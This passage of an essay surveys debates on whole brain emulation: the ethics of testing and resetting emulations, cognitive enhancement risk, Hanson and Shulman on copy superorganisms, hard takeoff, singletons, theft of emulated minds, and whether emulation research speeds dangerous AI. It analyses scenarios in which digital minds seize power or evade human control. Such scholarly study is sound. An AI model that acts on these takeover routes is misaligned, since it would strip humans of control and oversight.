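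If Searle and Block are right that an emulation might have no mind, resetting it might not wrong anyone, but the emulation would be just as dangerous. *The Interests of Digital Minds* points out that there are no clear and universally accepted criteria for when a system has experiences.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) develops the conflict through a fictional emulation called Emma. In the story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It puts her in virtual situations that set her values against the interests of humanity. Whenever she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They often trick her into thinking she has escaped into the real world. Even when she behaves well, they regularly erase her memory so that she can't plan against them.

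To make Emma useful, OpenMind also repeatedly returns her to a rested state instead of letting her sleep. For office work, it makes her believe she has just returned from a nice vacation. An automated process links her unwanted thoughts with stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having them. Finally, the engineers give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years for Emma and just under two calendar years.

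Bradley and Saad argue that such treatment would be grossly wrong if done to a human, and that Emma's mental abilities are at least equal to a normal adult's. They infer a strong presumption against creating and aligning minds like hers, and want to delay such minds until the ethical problems are resolved. They don't claim that it's impossible to create and align such minds ethically, or offer Emma's story as a prediction.

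Some of what happens to Emma results from the way OpenMind made her. Her brain starts as an average of thousands of others, barely works at first, and needs millions of years of trial and error to become coherent. A faithful scan of one well-chosen person should need far less repair. But the project would still want to confine and deceive the emulation to check its values. The more closely the emulation resembles a decent human being, the more reason there is to trust it, and the harder it is to justify treating it as a program.

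Some of OpenMind's methods might also be bad for safety, because they would make interviews with emulations less reliable. Interviews are one of the main advantages that emulations have over other digital minds. An emulation that has learned to fear certain thoughts will probably not mention them in an interview, and one that avoids reflecting on its values is less likely to notice that they have changed.

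Consent might solve part of the problem. Emma never agreed to anything, though her donors agreed to the scans. If an emulation were made from a single volunteer, she could agree before her death to years of testing, and the emulation would remember agreeing. But people in medical trials can normally withdraw at any time. An emulation with that right could end the tests just when its values had started to change. Without that right, it would be bound by a decision it might now reject.

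Milder controls would reduce the wrong without removing it. A project could store an unwanted emulation instead of deleting it, limit what it can reach instead of changing what it wants, and avoid tests that cause distress. *Sims and Vulnerability (2022)* argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. For example, a law could require an independent court rather than the owner to approve any deletion. The court would have to work quickly, because a day of deliberation would be almost three years for an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human.

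### Persson and Savulescu's argument about enhancement

Enhanced people would have full legal rights from the start, so nobody could lawfully test or reset them in this way. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous even if it left people's values exactly as they are. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument as five claims:

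1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions of people.
3. In a huge population, some people are bound to want to do so, unless humanity is morally much better than it is now.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
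5. Faster scientific progress is therefore in one respect a change for the worse, until effective moral enhancement exists.

Suppose, for example, that ten million people know how to make a weapon that could kill millions, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in any given year. The risk that someone uses it is about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century. If enhancement gave the same knowledge to 100 million people without making anyone more likely to use it, the risk would reach 63 per cent in a decade.

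Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral enhancement should be compulsory if safe and effective methods are developed. This almost follows from their reasoning, because people who want to commit mass murder are unlikely to volunteer for moral enhancement.

Harris disputed the first claim. Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which one man killed 32 people, and said that it is almost never possible to save that many people in the same few minutes. Harris replied with the example of Flight 253 to Detroit in 2009, on which a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, helped overpower a bomber and probably saved everyone on board. The example shows that a defender can do as much good as an attacker does harm, but only if he is in the right place, and an engineered disease might give nobody that opportunity.

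Harris's more important objection is that cognitive enhancement can itself improve people morally. Racial prejudice, for example, usually depends on false beliefs, which education and clearer thinking can correct. He doubted that a drug could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones, such as the aversion to people who torture. He also thought that making wrongdoing impossible would take away people's freedom, and that there is no virtue in doing right when one has no choice.

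Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answered that humans can already wipe out life on Earth and that traditional moral education is probably not enough to prevent it. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objected that biological moral enhancement needs much more science, so holding back cognitive enhancement could delay the remedy as well as the danger. According to the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Adam Carter and Emma Gordon consider moral and cognitive enhancement too closely connected to assess separately.

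The evidence on moral enhancement supports Harris's doubts about precision. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* reports that stimulation is likely to affect only specific capacities, and not always in the desired direction. For instance, more empathy may make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards outsiders.

Harris is less convincing about the few people who want to cause a catastrophe. Education may reduce prejudice in most people, but the argument concerns a tiny minority, some of whom may already be well educated. On the other hand, the small gains from present enhancement methods would add little to the danger, and ordinary education could spread dangerous knowledge much faster.

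### Intelligence and cooperation in the laboratory

Experiments can test the narrower question of whether more intelligent people cooperate more. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports an experiment with students at the University of Warwick. The students took an intelligence test and returned two days later to play games for money. The experimenters put those with higher scores in some sessions and those with lower scores in others, without telling them why. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part.

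The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points a player earns in one round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

After each round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing with the same partner, so it lasted four rounds on average. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 extra points in that round. But if the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the player can expect a total of 125 points (50 + 3 × 25), instead of the 192 (4 × 48) they could expect if both had kept cooperating.

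Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. The high-scoring group's cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the low-scoring group's stayed at about 40 per cent. Proto and colleagues attribute most of the difference to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. After a round in which both players had cooperated, those with lower scores were more likely to defect for the extra 2 points, which ended the cooperation. Such defections made up only about 2.5 per cent of choices, but their effects accumulated over the session.

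The more intelligent players were not simply nicer. In another version, the chance of continuing was 50 per cent, so games lasted two rounds on average. Cooperation was then low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session, where it rose. Compared with always defecting, a player who starts by cooperating and then copies her partner loses 13 points against someone who always defects, however long the game lasts. Against a partner who plays as she does, she gains 67 points in the longer game but only 21 in the shorter one. Her strategy therefore earns more points on average if more than 16 per cent of partners play the same way in the longer game, or more than 38 per cent in the shorter one. In the last shorter games, about 40 per cent of the high-scoring group played this way, so they had almost nothing to gain from it.

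When people of different ability played together without knowing one another's scores, the more intelligent did not seem to exploit the others, and earnings converged by the end. But *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues) found that disclosing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners who scored lower. In another game, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. Enhanced people would often know that they were dealing with unenhanced ones, so the results with disclosure are probably more relevant.

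None of these experiments raised anyone's intelligence, and all the players were within the ordinary human range. Each player could also punish a partner who defected, which made cooperation profitable. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than its partners, or expected to soon be beyond their control, would have little reason to fear punishment. Its choice would be closer to the one in a single round of the game, where defecting earns 50 points and cooperating earns 48.

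## Competition, cooperation and power among copied minds

Even if every emulation kept its original values, the values of the emulated population could change quickly, because some people would make far more copies of themselves than others. After a few years, the people running the world might resemble a handful of unusual volunteers. Hanson described this selection in 1994, and he and Carl Shulman have since disagreed about what groups it would produce and whether anyone could control them.

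### Selection among copies

Suppose 1,000 people become emulations. Of these, 999 are reluctant to copy themselves, and their numbers double once a year. The other likes having copies, and her numbers double every month. Her copies equal everyone else in number after about eleven months. After two years, there are nearly 17 million of her and about 4,000 of the rest. The reluctant group has fallen from 99.9 per cent of the population to about 0.02 per cent, although nobody has died or changed their mind about copying.

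The pace depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If the eager type doubles every *a* months and the reluctant type every *b* months, the ratio of eager to reluctant copies doubles every *ab*/(*b* − *a*) months. With doubling times of ten and twelve months, the eager volunteer's copies would need about 50 years to catch up, leaving plenty of time to pass a law against them.

Once all the hardware is in use, one type of emulation can grow in number only by displacing another. An emulation has to pay for hardware while she rests as well as while she works. If hardware rents for $10 an hour, an emulation who works 16 hours a day needs to earn $15 an hour, while one content to work 20 hours needs only $12. If copies of the second emulation push the wage down to $12, the first can't pay her rent unless she has savings.

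Hanson expected that the values of the few volunteers willing to work for the lowest pay would soon dominate. Selection of this kind is slow among biological humans. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a tiny minority. Emulations could go through the same number of generations in a few years.

A lineage that made copies without considering whether they could earn enough to support themselves would be numerous for a while, but would eventually lose ground to lineages that invested in skills, or in leisure where it raised productivity. Hanson thought competition would remove only the "frills" that add nothing to long-term productivity. Raising children would probably be one of these frills, because an adult copy can start work immediately.

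Selection would also favour a relaxed attitude to death. A new copy might cost $1,000 and have a one-in-ten chance of earning $20,000 before its money runs out and it loses its hardware. An emulation who regards that loss as death will refuse to make the copy. Another may accept because she thinks the loss no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, and over many such ventures her lineage will, on average, double the money it invests.

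Lenders could speed this up by looking for people with suitable values. Hanson feared that someone might also try drugs or torture, restarting a copy from the same point until the treatment worked, though he suspected people already vary enough to make this unnecessary. If scanning stayed expensive, or the first emulations ran fast enough to gain much more experience than later ones, billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

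The discussion so far has assumed that emulations choose whether to be copied. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Whole brain emulation* predicts that most copies will be made this way, with an emulation copying herself for each job she accepts, but mentions unregulated cases in which she could not refuse. Selection would then favour whatever traits owners wanted. Caplan, who expected owners to enslave emulations, argued on Econlib that owners could push a few dozen copies to their limits, then demand the same of all the others.

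Selection of either kind requires copies that can pay for themselves. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that a copy would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and very few could earn that much.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In Hanson's scenario, emulations compete mostly as individuals or loose families. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that the winners would be superorganisms, groups of copies that act as a unit and whose members will sacrifice themselves for it.

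Much of a superorganism's advantage would come from its members' willingness to be deleted. Restarting rested copies and experimenting on large numbers of them both require deleting copies to free the hardware, and a copy who wanted to go on living would try to escape. Shulman thought that fresh copies might raise output severalfold on short tasks, and that the gains from experiments would accumulate from one round to the next.

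The copies could trust one another because they start with the same motives. The group could exhaustively test some of them, by putting them in staged situations and inspecting their software, and so learn about all of them. Their values might drift apart later, but copies who agreed to be deleted after a short time would not live long enough for that to happen.

Trust would also save money. A firm that had spent heavily on training a superb engineer would normally need patents or copyright to stop her copies from multiplying until their wages barely covered the cost of their hardware. Copies who shared the firm's aims would limit their own numbers without that legal protection.

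Shulman thought that some people already hold views that would let them agree to live like this. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. Shulman acknowledged that the survey covered only the case of a successor. A deleted copy leaves behind something more like a twin, whose survival is harder to regard as one's own.

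Loyalty could have other sources. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Emulations might also make their copies more loyal than they are. Someone who cares only about her future selves and is about to split into two copies has reason to want each copy to care about the other as much as about itself.

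Shulman then argued that when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a small advantage determines who can afford to exist. If ordinary emulations need $10 of hardware to do a job and members of a superorganism need $9, competition will push the wage below $10 and the ordinary emulations will go broke.

A government could forbid superorganisms, but other governments might not. If two economies start at the same size and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months, the faster one will be 64 times larger after a year and could perhaps disarm the slower one.

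A superorganism might also be more willing to fight. In Shulman's example, a surprise attack would completely destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, the losses would be no worse than the deletions of a normal working day, and a population that doubled every month would recover in a little over three months.

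The trust that makes these groups dangerous could also help them keep the peace. Shulman imagined two hostile countries, each governed by copies of a different person, that want to ban a dangerous technology. Joint teams of copies from both governments would inspect both territories from inside a tamper-proof program whose code anyone could read. They could send only short, public messages, and any inspector could raise the alarm alone. After each inspection, the team would return to its earlier saved state and forget any military secrets it had seen, so each country could accept inspections without revealing those secrets to the other.

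With enough members, such a scheme would amount to a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level in the world. There might be one inspector for every other resident. Shulman noted that a singleton could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

But copies share the same blind spots, so an argument or software attack that subverted one of a country's inspectors would probably subvert them all.

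On Shulman's account, biological humans would have to exert control early. He suggested that they select, test and educate the first emulations so that the superorganisms these emulations formed would have benevolent values. The superorganisms would enforce the rules from then on.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson divided Shulman's paper into two arguments. The more general one is that coordination brings huge gains, shared values make it easier, and sharing values takes little effort. He guessed that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file, and that installing the same file in every part of a large system would be no harder than installing a different one in each.

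Hanson answered that nature and human history suggest otherwise. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and family members more closely than members of a species. Teams and firms are more united than nations. If values were easy to share, loyalty on the largest scales should be more common. He offered some reasons why it isn't. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and parts of a system that adapt to different conditions may develop different values, which could be hard to detect and correct. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. If more sharing proved worthwhile, groups should grow somewhat, but not enough to include the whole world.

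Hanson's main objection to the other argument, which concerns emulations in particular, was that running only short-lived copies of one central mind would reduce innovation. Copies that worked for years at different jobs would each learn something, but it might be impossible to merge what they had learned. The single copy that was best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also doubted that testing for loyalty would have no drawbacks. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted people to loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

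He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, and they did not need to share values with their competitors. Emulations would have an advantage over farmers, because a copy could agree to the terms of its life before it existed, including that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from theft or enslavement by copies of other people. Extending those rights to dealings among copies of the same person would require little more.

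Hanson later conceded that where training is expensive, all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that these copies would find it a little easier to agree. He saw no reason for this to produce much more unity on larger scales.

The objection about innovation is good, but it applies mainly to a superorganism with a single template. A group could keep a saved specialist for every trade, and Shulman allowed for saving a new state after a copy learned something. Hanson's case for contracts is strongest inside a country with working courts. It doesn't apply to the example of the surprise attack, because no court could punish the attacker. The contracts also require someone to evict copies who may regret having agreed.

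Hanson's idea of control differs from Shulman's. Hanson wants institutions that let minds with different values live together, and he does not expect anyone to direct where society as a whole goes.

### Whether the first project could take over

Two years before the paper, the same two men argued on Overcoming Bias about who would have power at the beginning. In Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), a project starts selling emulations once they cost much less than the wages of some profession. The revenue would be irresistible even if sales made leaks more likely, but customers and regulators might take months or years to accept the product.

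Shulman replied in a post called "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". An emulation cheap enough to sell, he pointed out, is also cheap enough to put to work on better emulations. The project could run its own best engineers in large numbers instead of hiring people who would first have to learn its design. He described the process with an equation:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the amount of research done so far, in researcher-years, and *h* is the amount of hardware. The efficiency *e*, which depends on *s*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Shulman concluded that ten times more hardware than steady growth requires would bring an immediate explosion.

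That claim is too strong. If *h* stays constant over time, making it ten times larger only makes everything happen ten times faster, so a year's progress takes about five weeks. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on how *e* responds to research. Hanson expected the easy savings to run out quickly. Shulman thought plenty would remain, because a few thousand human engineers would still be making substantial progress when emulations first became cheaper than human staff.

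He expected a government to hand over much of the country's computing capacity, which he thought could run many millions of copies. If a copy costs $200 an hour to run and a chip costs $2 an hour, each copy would use 100 chips, and the 40 million chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run 400,000 copies. That is well short of millions but far more researchers than the project started with. A firm without government backing could sell music, games and books online without revealing who wrote them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with computers to spare.

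Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion" because a profitable product makes its owner rich, but other rich people can invest in research too. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Hanson replied that this ignores opportunity cost. If an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and customers will pay $200 for her time, the project gives up $200 for every hour it uses her itself, so her research costs it as much as it would cost a customer.

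This holds only if rivals can rent her for the same work. A project that refused to let anyone else use its emulations for research on emulation would keep the advantage. Shulman argued that even a firm that cared only about profit would do better to refuse at first and improve the design in private, because competition would destroy most of the design's value once it leaked. Yudkowsky added that many information companies already sell services while keeping their source code private. James Miller, another participant, pointed out that a rival with good prospects could raise all the money it needed. But the money would not immediately give the rival the design.

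The exchange became heated when it turned to war. Shulman had suggested that a leading power might gain by killing everyone else and taking sole control of future resources. Hanson compared this suggestion to a "crazy paranoid" rant. Miller defended Shulman by imagining ten people on an island with limited food, where any one of them might live longest by killing the rest. Hanson replied that war is rare and becoming rarer, and that people who expect total war help to cause it. He saw emulation as a technology that lowers costs, as most do, unlike nuclear weapons, which are good only for war.

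Shulman said he did not think peace was impossible. He said an arms race over a technology that might give the winner everything could end safely only through treaties backed by inspection or through trust in the leader's motives, and he preferred treaties. He thought governments would rather let private citizens own nuclear missiles than knowingly leave such a technology in private hands.

Both positions depend on the pace of improvement, as Yudkowsky recognised when he joked that any sufficiently slow takeoff "is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". If the leader is only a few weeks ahead, markets will spread the gains, as Hanson expects, unless the leader can complete a decade of research in those weeks. In that case, rivals may have no worthwhile investments left.

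### Unchecked competition or a singleton

A world in which nobody takes over could also end badly. Shulman's paper draws on Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which it summarises as warning that unrestrained competition among emulations could remove most happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. Evolution need not lead to richer minds, though people tend to assume it does because it produced theirs. Play and music survived among humans under past conditions, but nothing guarantees that they would be an advantage in an economy of software. Bostrom imagined emulations replacing parts of their own minds with more efficient standard modules until no conscious person was left, while the economy kept growing.

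Competition could destroy valuable parts of emulated minds even if no emulation wanted this. Suppose engineers keep finding alterations that each raise output by 10 per cent but have a 2 per cent chance of destroying something valuable in the mind. An emulation that refuses them falls behind and cannot pay for hardware. One that accepts 50 of them has 117 times its original output and about a 36 per cent chance of having lost nothing valuable.

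Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, which could tax or ban the most ruthless ways of competing so that minds with a life outside work could afford to exist. It would have to cover the whole world, because any region it left out would grow faster and eventually overpower it. Shulman adds that it would have to be in place before colonists left for other stars, since Hanson had argued that competing colonists might spend almost all the resources they found on travelling faster.

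The drawback of a singleton is that it concentrates power. A singleton with bad values would have no rival to stop it, and its ability to prevent challenges, which makes it useful, would also make its mistakes permanent. A singleton could be a democratic world government rather than a dictator, or perhaps a treaty that every power could enforce.

In Bostrom's sense, the future is under control if some agency (a "singleton"), whoever it is, can set the terms of competition. People alive at the start of the transition might have no say in it. They could control the transition only if they, or institutions they accept, chose the singleton and could still correct it.

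### Stolen minds and stolen computers

Markets, treaties and singletons all depend on someone being able to protect the computers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) focused on this problem. They concluded that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if attackers can easily steal that time.

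Stealing an emulation would be worse than stealing ordinary software because the stolen program is a person who can work. In 1994 Hanson warned that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies in hidden places, working as slaves under torture. He thought emulations might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy the brain if anyone breaks in. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson added that theft could also expose secrets and cause investors to lose money. A stolen copy of a general would know the general's plans, and a stolen copy of an expensively trained engineer could ruin whoever paid for the training.

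Stolen hardware could make conflict very fast. Attackers who captured a data centre could fill it with copies of their best hackers, then use those copies to attack the next one. At a thousand times human speed, the copies would get six weeks of working time in each hour. Defenders could run fast copies too, but biological commanders could not follow the fighting, and each side would be tempted to strike first. In 1994, by contrast, Hanson saw no clear military implications beyond the general risks of rapid change.

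Eckersley and Sandberg thought it safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because processors would then be slower, making its effects more gradual. Hanson had similarly argued that a delayed transition would be more sudden and give the first emulations a larger lead. Eckersley and Sandberg suggested, less confidently, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would be larger. That would presumably leave less power with any one person's copies.

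Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on security. If computers can be kept secure, open development makes emulation safer, presumably because many groups could have emulations and none would have a monopoly. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, because thieves would know how to run stolen emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open science and open-source software because of some arguments that secure computers are possible.

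As a compromise, a project could publish its software but keep the scans secret. That would protect the people scanned only while their files stayed encrypted, and a computer normally has to decrypt a mind to run it. Shulman's inspectors would have the same problem, because a government that could secretly alter them would control the inspections. For Eckersley and Sandberg, control therefore begins with owners being able to decide what runs on their own machines.

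### What could become of unmodified humans

Hanson expected most biological humans to live on income from their investments once they could no longer compete for work. In his 1994 essay, he told readers who did not want to be copied to get used to the idea of "a rich but marginalized lineage".

Hanson recommended integrating emulations into society as fully as possible to keep the peace. Short people could in theory kill all the tall people, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because another group might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore warned against banishing emulations to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. The comparison is only partly reassuring because emulations, unlike short people, could think a thousand times faster than their neighbors and double in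 number every month.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls the rentier scenario too optimistic, because very intelligent emulations would probably find a way to take the humans' income. Humans would then die out unless the emulations gave them welfare. *Superintelligence 18*, another post for the reading group on Bostrom's book, instead predicts that biological humans will do well if they own some capital, don't lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvres, and don't have too many children. It describes these risks as not very large.

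Small losses of wealth would matter more for human owners' power than for their comfort. If the economy doubled every month, and owners lost 5 per cent of their wealth each month to fees, taxes and fraud, their share of the world's wealth would halve about every fourteen months. Their wealth would still grow by 90 per cent a month.

Emulations might not need to steal to gain power. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". If every copy had a vote, for example, one emulation whose copies doubled monthly could outvote a country of ten million people after two years. Denying copies the vote would protect the humans but prevent the full integration that Hanson thought would keep the peace.

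Chalmers listed four possible outcomes for humans in a world with far more intelligent minds: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans would have little or no contact with the new minds, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. He compared this to a country that closes itself off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, humans would share a world with minds that thought enormously faster. Chalmers thought this might be unworkable and would in any case make human lives less significant. Hanson's rentiers would be in this position, however rich they were.

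Chalmers also doubted that the law would protect humans. Minds much more powerful than humans, with different values, would have little reason to obey human laws, and their own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. He suggested making the first such minds unwilling to create successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

He preferred integration, in which humans become superintelligent through enhancement, or through emulation followed by enhancement. They would then have a say in the new world as the equals of its other inhabitants. To keep up in the long run, they would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. Anyone who declined would be left with one of the other three options.

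## Whether emulation or enhancement should come before advanced AI

Chalmers's preferred outcome, in which humans join the new minds as equals, requires emulation or strong enhancement to arrive before AI designed from scratch has left humans far behind. Some researchers have therefore wanted to speed up work on emulation. Others think this would bring dangerous AI sooner, because people can use the same knowledge of the brain to build either. Researchers also disagree about which order would be safer and whether anyone could change it.

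### Emulation as a platform for building AI

Salamon and Shulman did not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so emulation would lead to AI unless someone stopped the research permanently. Salamon described four states in which the world could settle: human extinction, totalitarianism, an intelligence explosion that people control, and one that they don't. She thought that developing emulation on the way would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

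One reason was that fast emulations could do more work before rivals caught up. By her account, the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the atomic bomb. If a project had the same lead in emulation and ran its emulations a thousand times faster than humans, they would have 4,000 years of working time to design a safe AI. At five times human speed, the maximum in the 2026 estimate, they would have 20 years, which would help but would not be enough for the project to stop worrying about its rivals.

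Emulations might also find AI easier to supervise. Salamon cited Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so the AI programs they were testing would not seem to them to get faster from year to year. This would help only with faster chips, because developers could still build larger AI systems if the number of chips kept growing.

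Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come before advanced AI. Emulation requires progress in computers, brain imaging and neuroscience, which also helps people build AI that resembles the brain. Extra funding would be useful only if it sped up emulation more than AI. She concluded that the idea was at least worth investigating.

### Two transitions instead of one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered the total risk of each path. Humanity has to survive one transition if AI comes first, but if emulation comes first, it has to survive the arrival of emulations and then that of AI.

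Suppose, purely for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and that introducing emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. If *x* is the risk from AI once emulations exist, the emulation route is safer only if

(1 − 0.1)(1 − *x*) > 0.7

so *x* must be below about 22 per cent. Emulations would have to reduce the danger of AI by about a quarter just to make up for the danger they introduced.

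Bostrom also warned that a project aiming at emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's mechanisms. Researchers could learn enough about the brain to build such an AI, but not enough to copy a person's motives. He thought it might be more dangerous than AI designed without reference to the brain. In the same illustration, if half of all attempts at emulation ended in neuromorphic AI with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, the risk from AI after a successful emulation would have to fall from 30 per cent to about 11 per cent for the attempt to be worthwhile.

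Bostrom did not rule out promoting emulation. He thought it would appeal mainly to someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, worried little about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway.

### The case against emulation research

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026) extends the concern about neuromorphic AI to almost any research aimed at emulating a whole person. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI safety theory, thinks a faithful emulation would be very good for humanity. It would start with human values, could make itself more intelligent, and might then end the danger from AI. But he objects to what researchers would produce on the way to such an emulation.

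Some features of the brain are much harder to study than others, so he expects researchers to have partial brain emulations long before they have a whole one. A partial emulation, as he uses the term, need not talk or think. Even a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron could count if it captured something that makes human brains powerful.

If these partial results are too weak to improve AI, the project is still far from its goal. If they are powerful, they will probably be used by AI developers, who are better at finding applications for them and whose systems do not have to be human. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would do harm, and that only almost complete success would do good.

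He considers several ways around this and finds none of them convincing:

- A project could keep its results secret until it succeeded. But the work would take many years and many people, and the mere knowledge that something is possible tends to spread.
- Researchers could try to copy the brain without understanding it. In practice they would have to build and test partial models, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.
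- They could leave out the slow changes that store memories. The emulation might then behave like a person for about a minute, which he thinks would be roughly as useful as a modern language model.
- They could fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. This would make the model more capable without making it much more human, and would show AI developers how to do the same.

A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* saw early results as an advantage. Neuroscience aimed at emulation might lead to fast brain–computer interfaces long before it produced a digital person, and those interfaces might help people make AI safe. Both views could be right about different results, since a learning rule is more useful to an AI developer than a better electrode.

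### Flourish and the brain's "core algorithm"

At least one AI company is already looking for results of this kind. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), investors valued Flourish at $2.5 billion in June 2026, and Bezos provided about a fifth of the $500 million round. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, founded the company in 2025. It aims to cut AI's power use by more than a factor of ten. Its scientists plan to use electron microscopes to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that many researchers think play a key role in processing information.

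Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* describes Flourish's long-term bet that neuroscientists and AI researchers together can find that algorithm and build AI on it. Flourish also plans to release a model that can learn continuously. Brain models with frozen connections lack this ability, so a discovery that filled this gap in a human emulation could be commercially valuable to Flourish well before anyone had a complete scan of a human brain.

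Flourish has far more money than emulation researchers do. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $20 million a year, Flourish's funding round would pay for 25 years of emulation research.

The company is evidence that AI developers want such results, but not that emulation research has given them any. Benson-Tilsen accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. He says this is because neuroscience has not progressed far enough to offer much. That may be true, but it makes his argument hard to test before the harm occurs.

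Flourish could also weaken the case against emulation. Benson-Tilsen concedes that if Flourish or another group discovered how the brain learns, an emulation project would have little dangerous knowledge left to reveal. It might then be worth racing to finish a human emulation before anyone used the discovery to build a dangerous AI.

### How much emulation research would help AI

One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post argued that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience. The commenter added that if governments banned AI research, nobody could use what leaked. Benson-Tilsen replied that emulation research would be a form of AI research and would undermine the ban.

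He also found a tension in the commenter's position. Emulation can rescue humanity from AI only if a human brain has some important ability that AI still lacks, but a project close to success would have reproduced that ability on a computer, where other people could use it. This reply is strong against anyone who values emulations for their intelligence and weaker against someone who values them for their human motives, because a partial emulation might add nothing to what AI can already do.

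*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to AI and this work would be a small part of neuroscience. If so, an ordinary research grant would do almost no harm. The estimate is less informative about a project close to success, which is the case that worries Benson-Tilsen most.

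*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop where Sandberg and Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, concluded that emulation research might not help AI much. Wiley suggests this is because emulation depends more on reproducing how neurons work at a low level than on understanding the brain's algorithms.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, considers copying a brain without understanding it impractical. He points out that even the fastest modern computer cannot simulate every transistor of the simple 1972 video game *Pong* in real time. The comparison shows that simulating a machine in too much detail is wasteful, but not that a model at the level of synapses would be too slow. The 2026 estimate suggests that such a model could run on existing chips. But the estimate assumes that researchers already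 know the rules by which synapses change, and finding those rules would provide the kind of understanding that could help AI developers.

### Mapping the brain's motives

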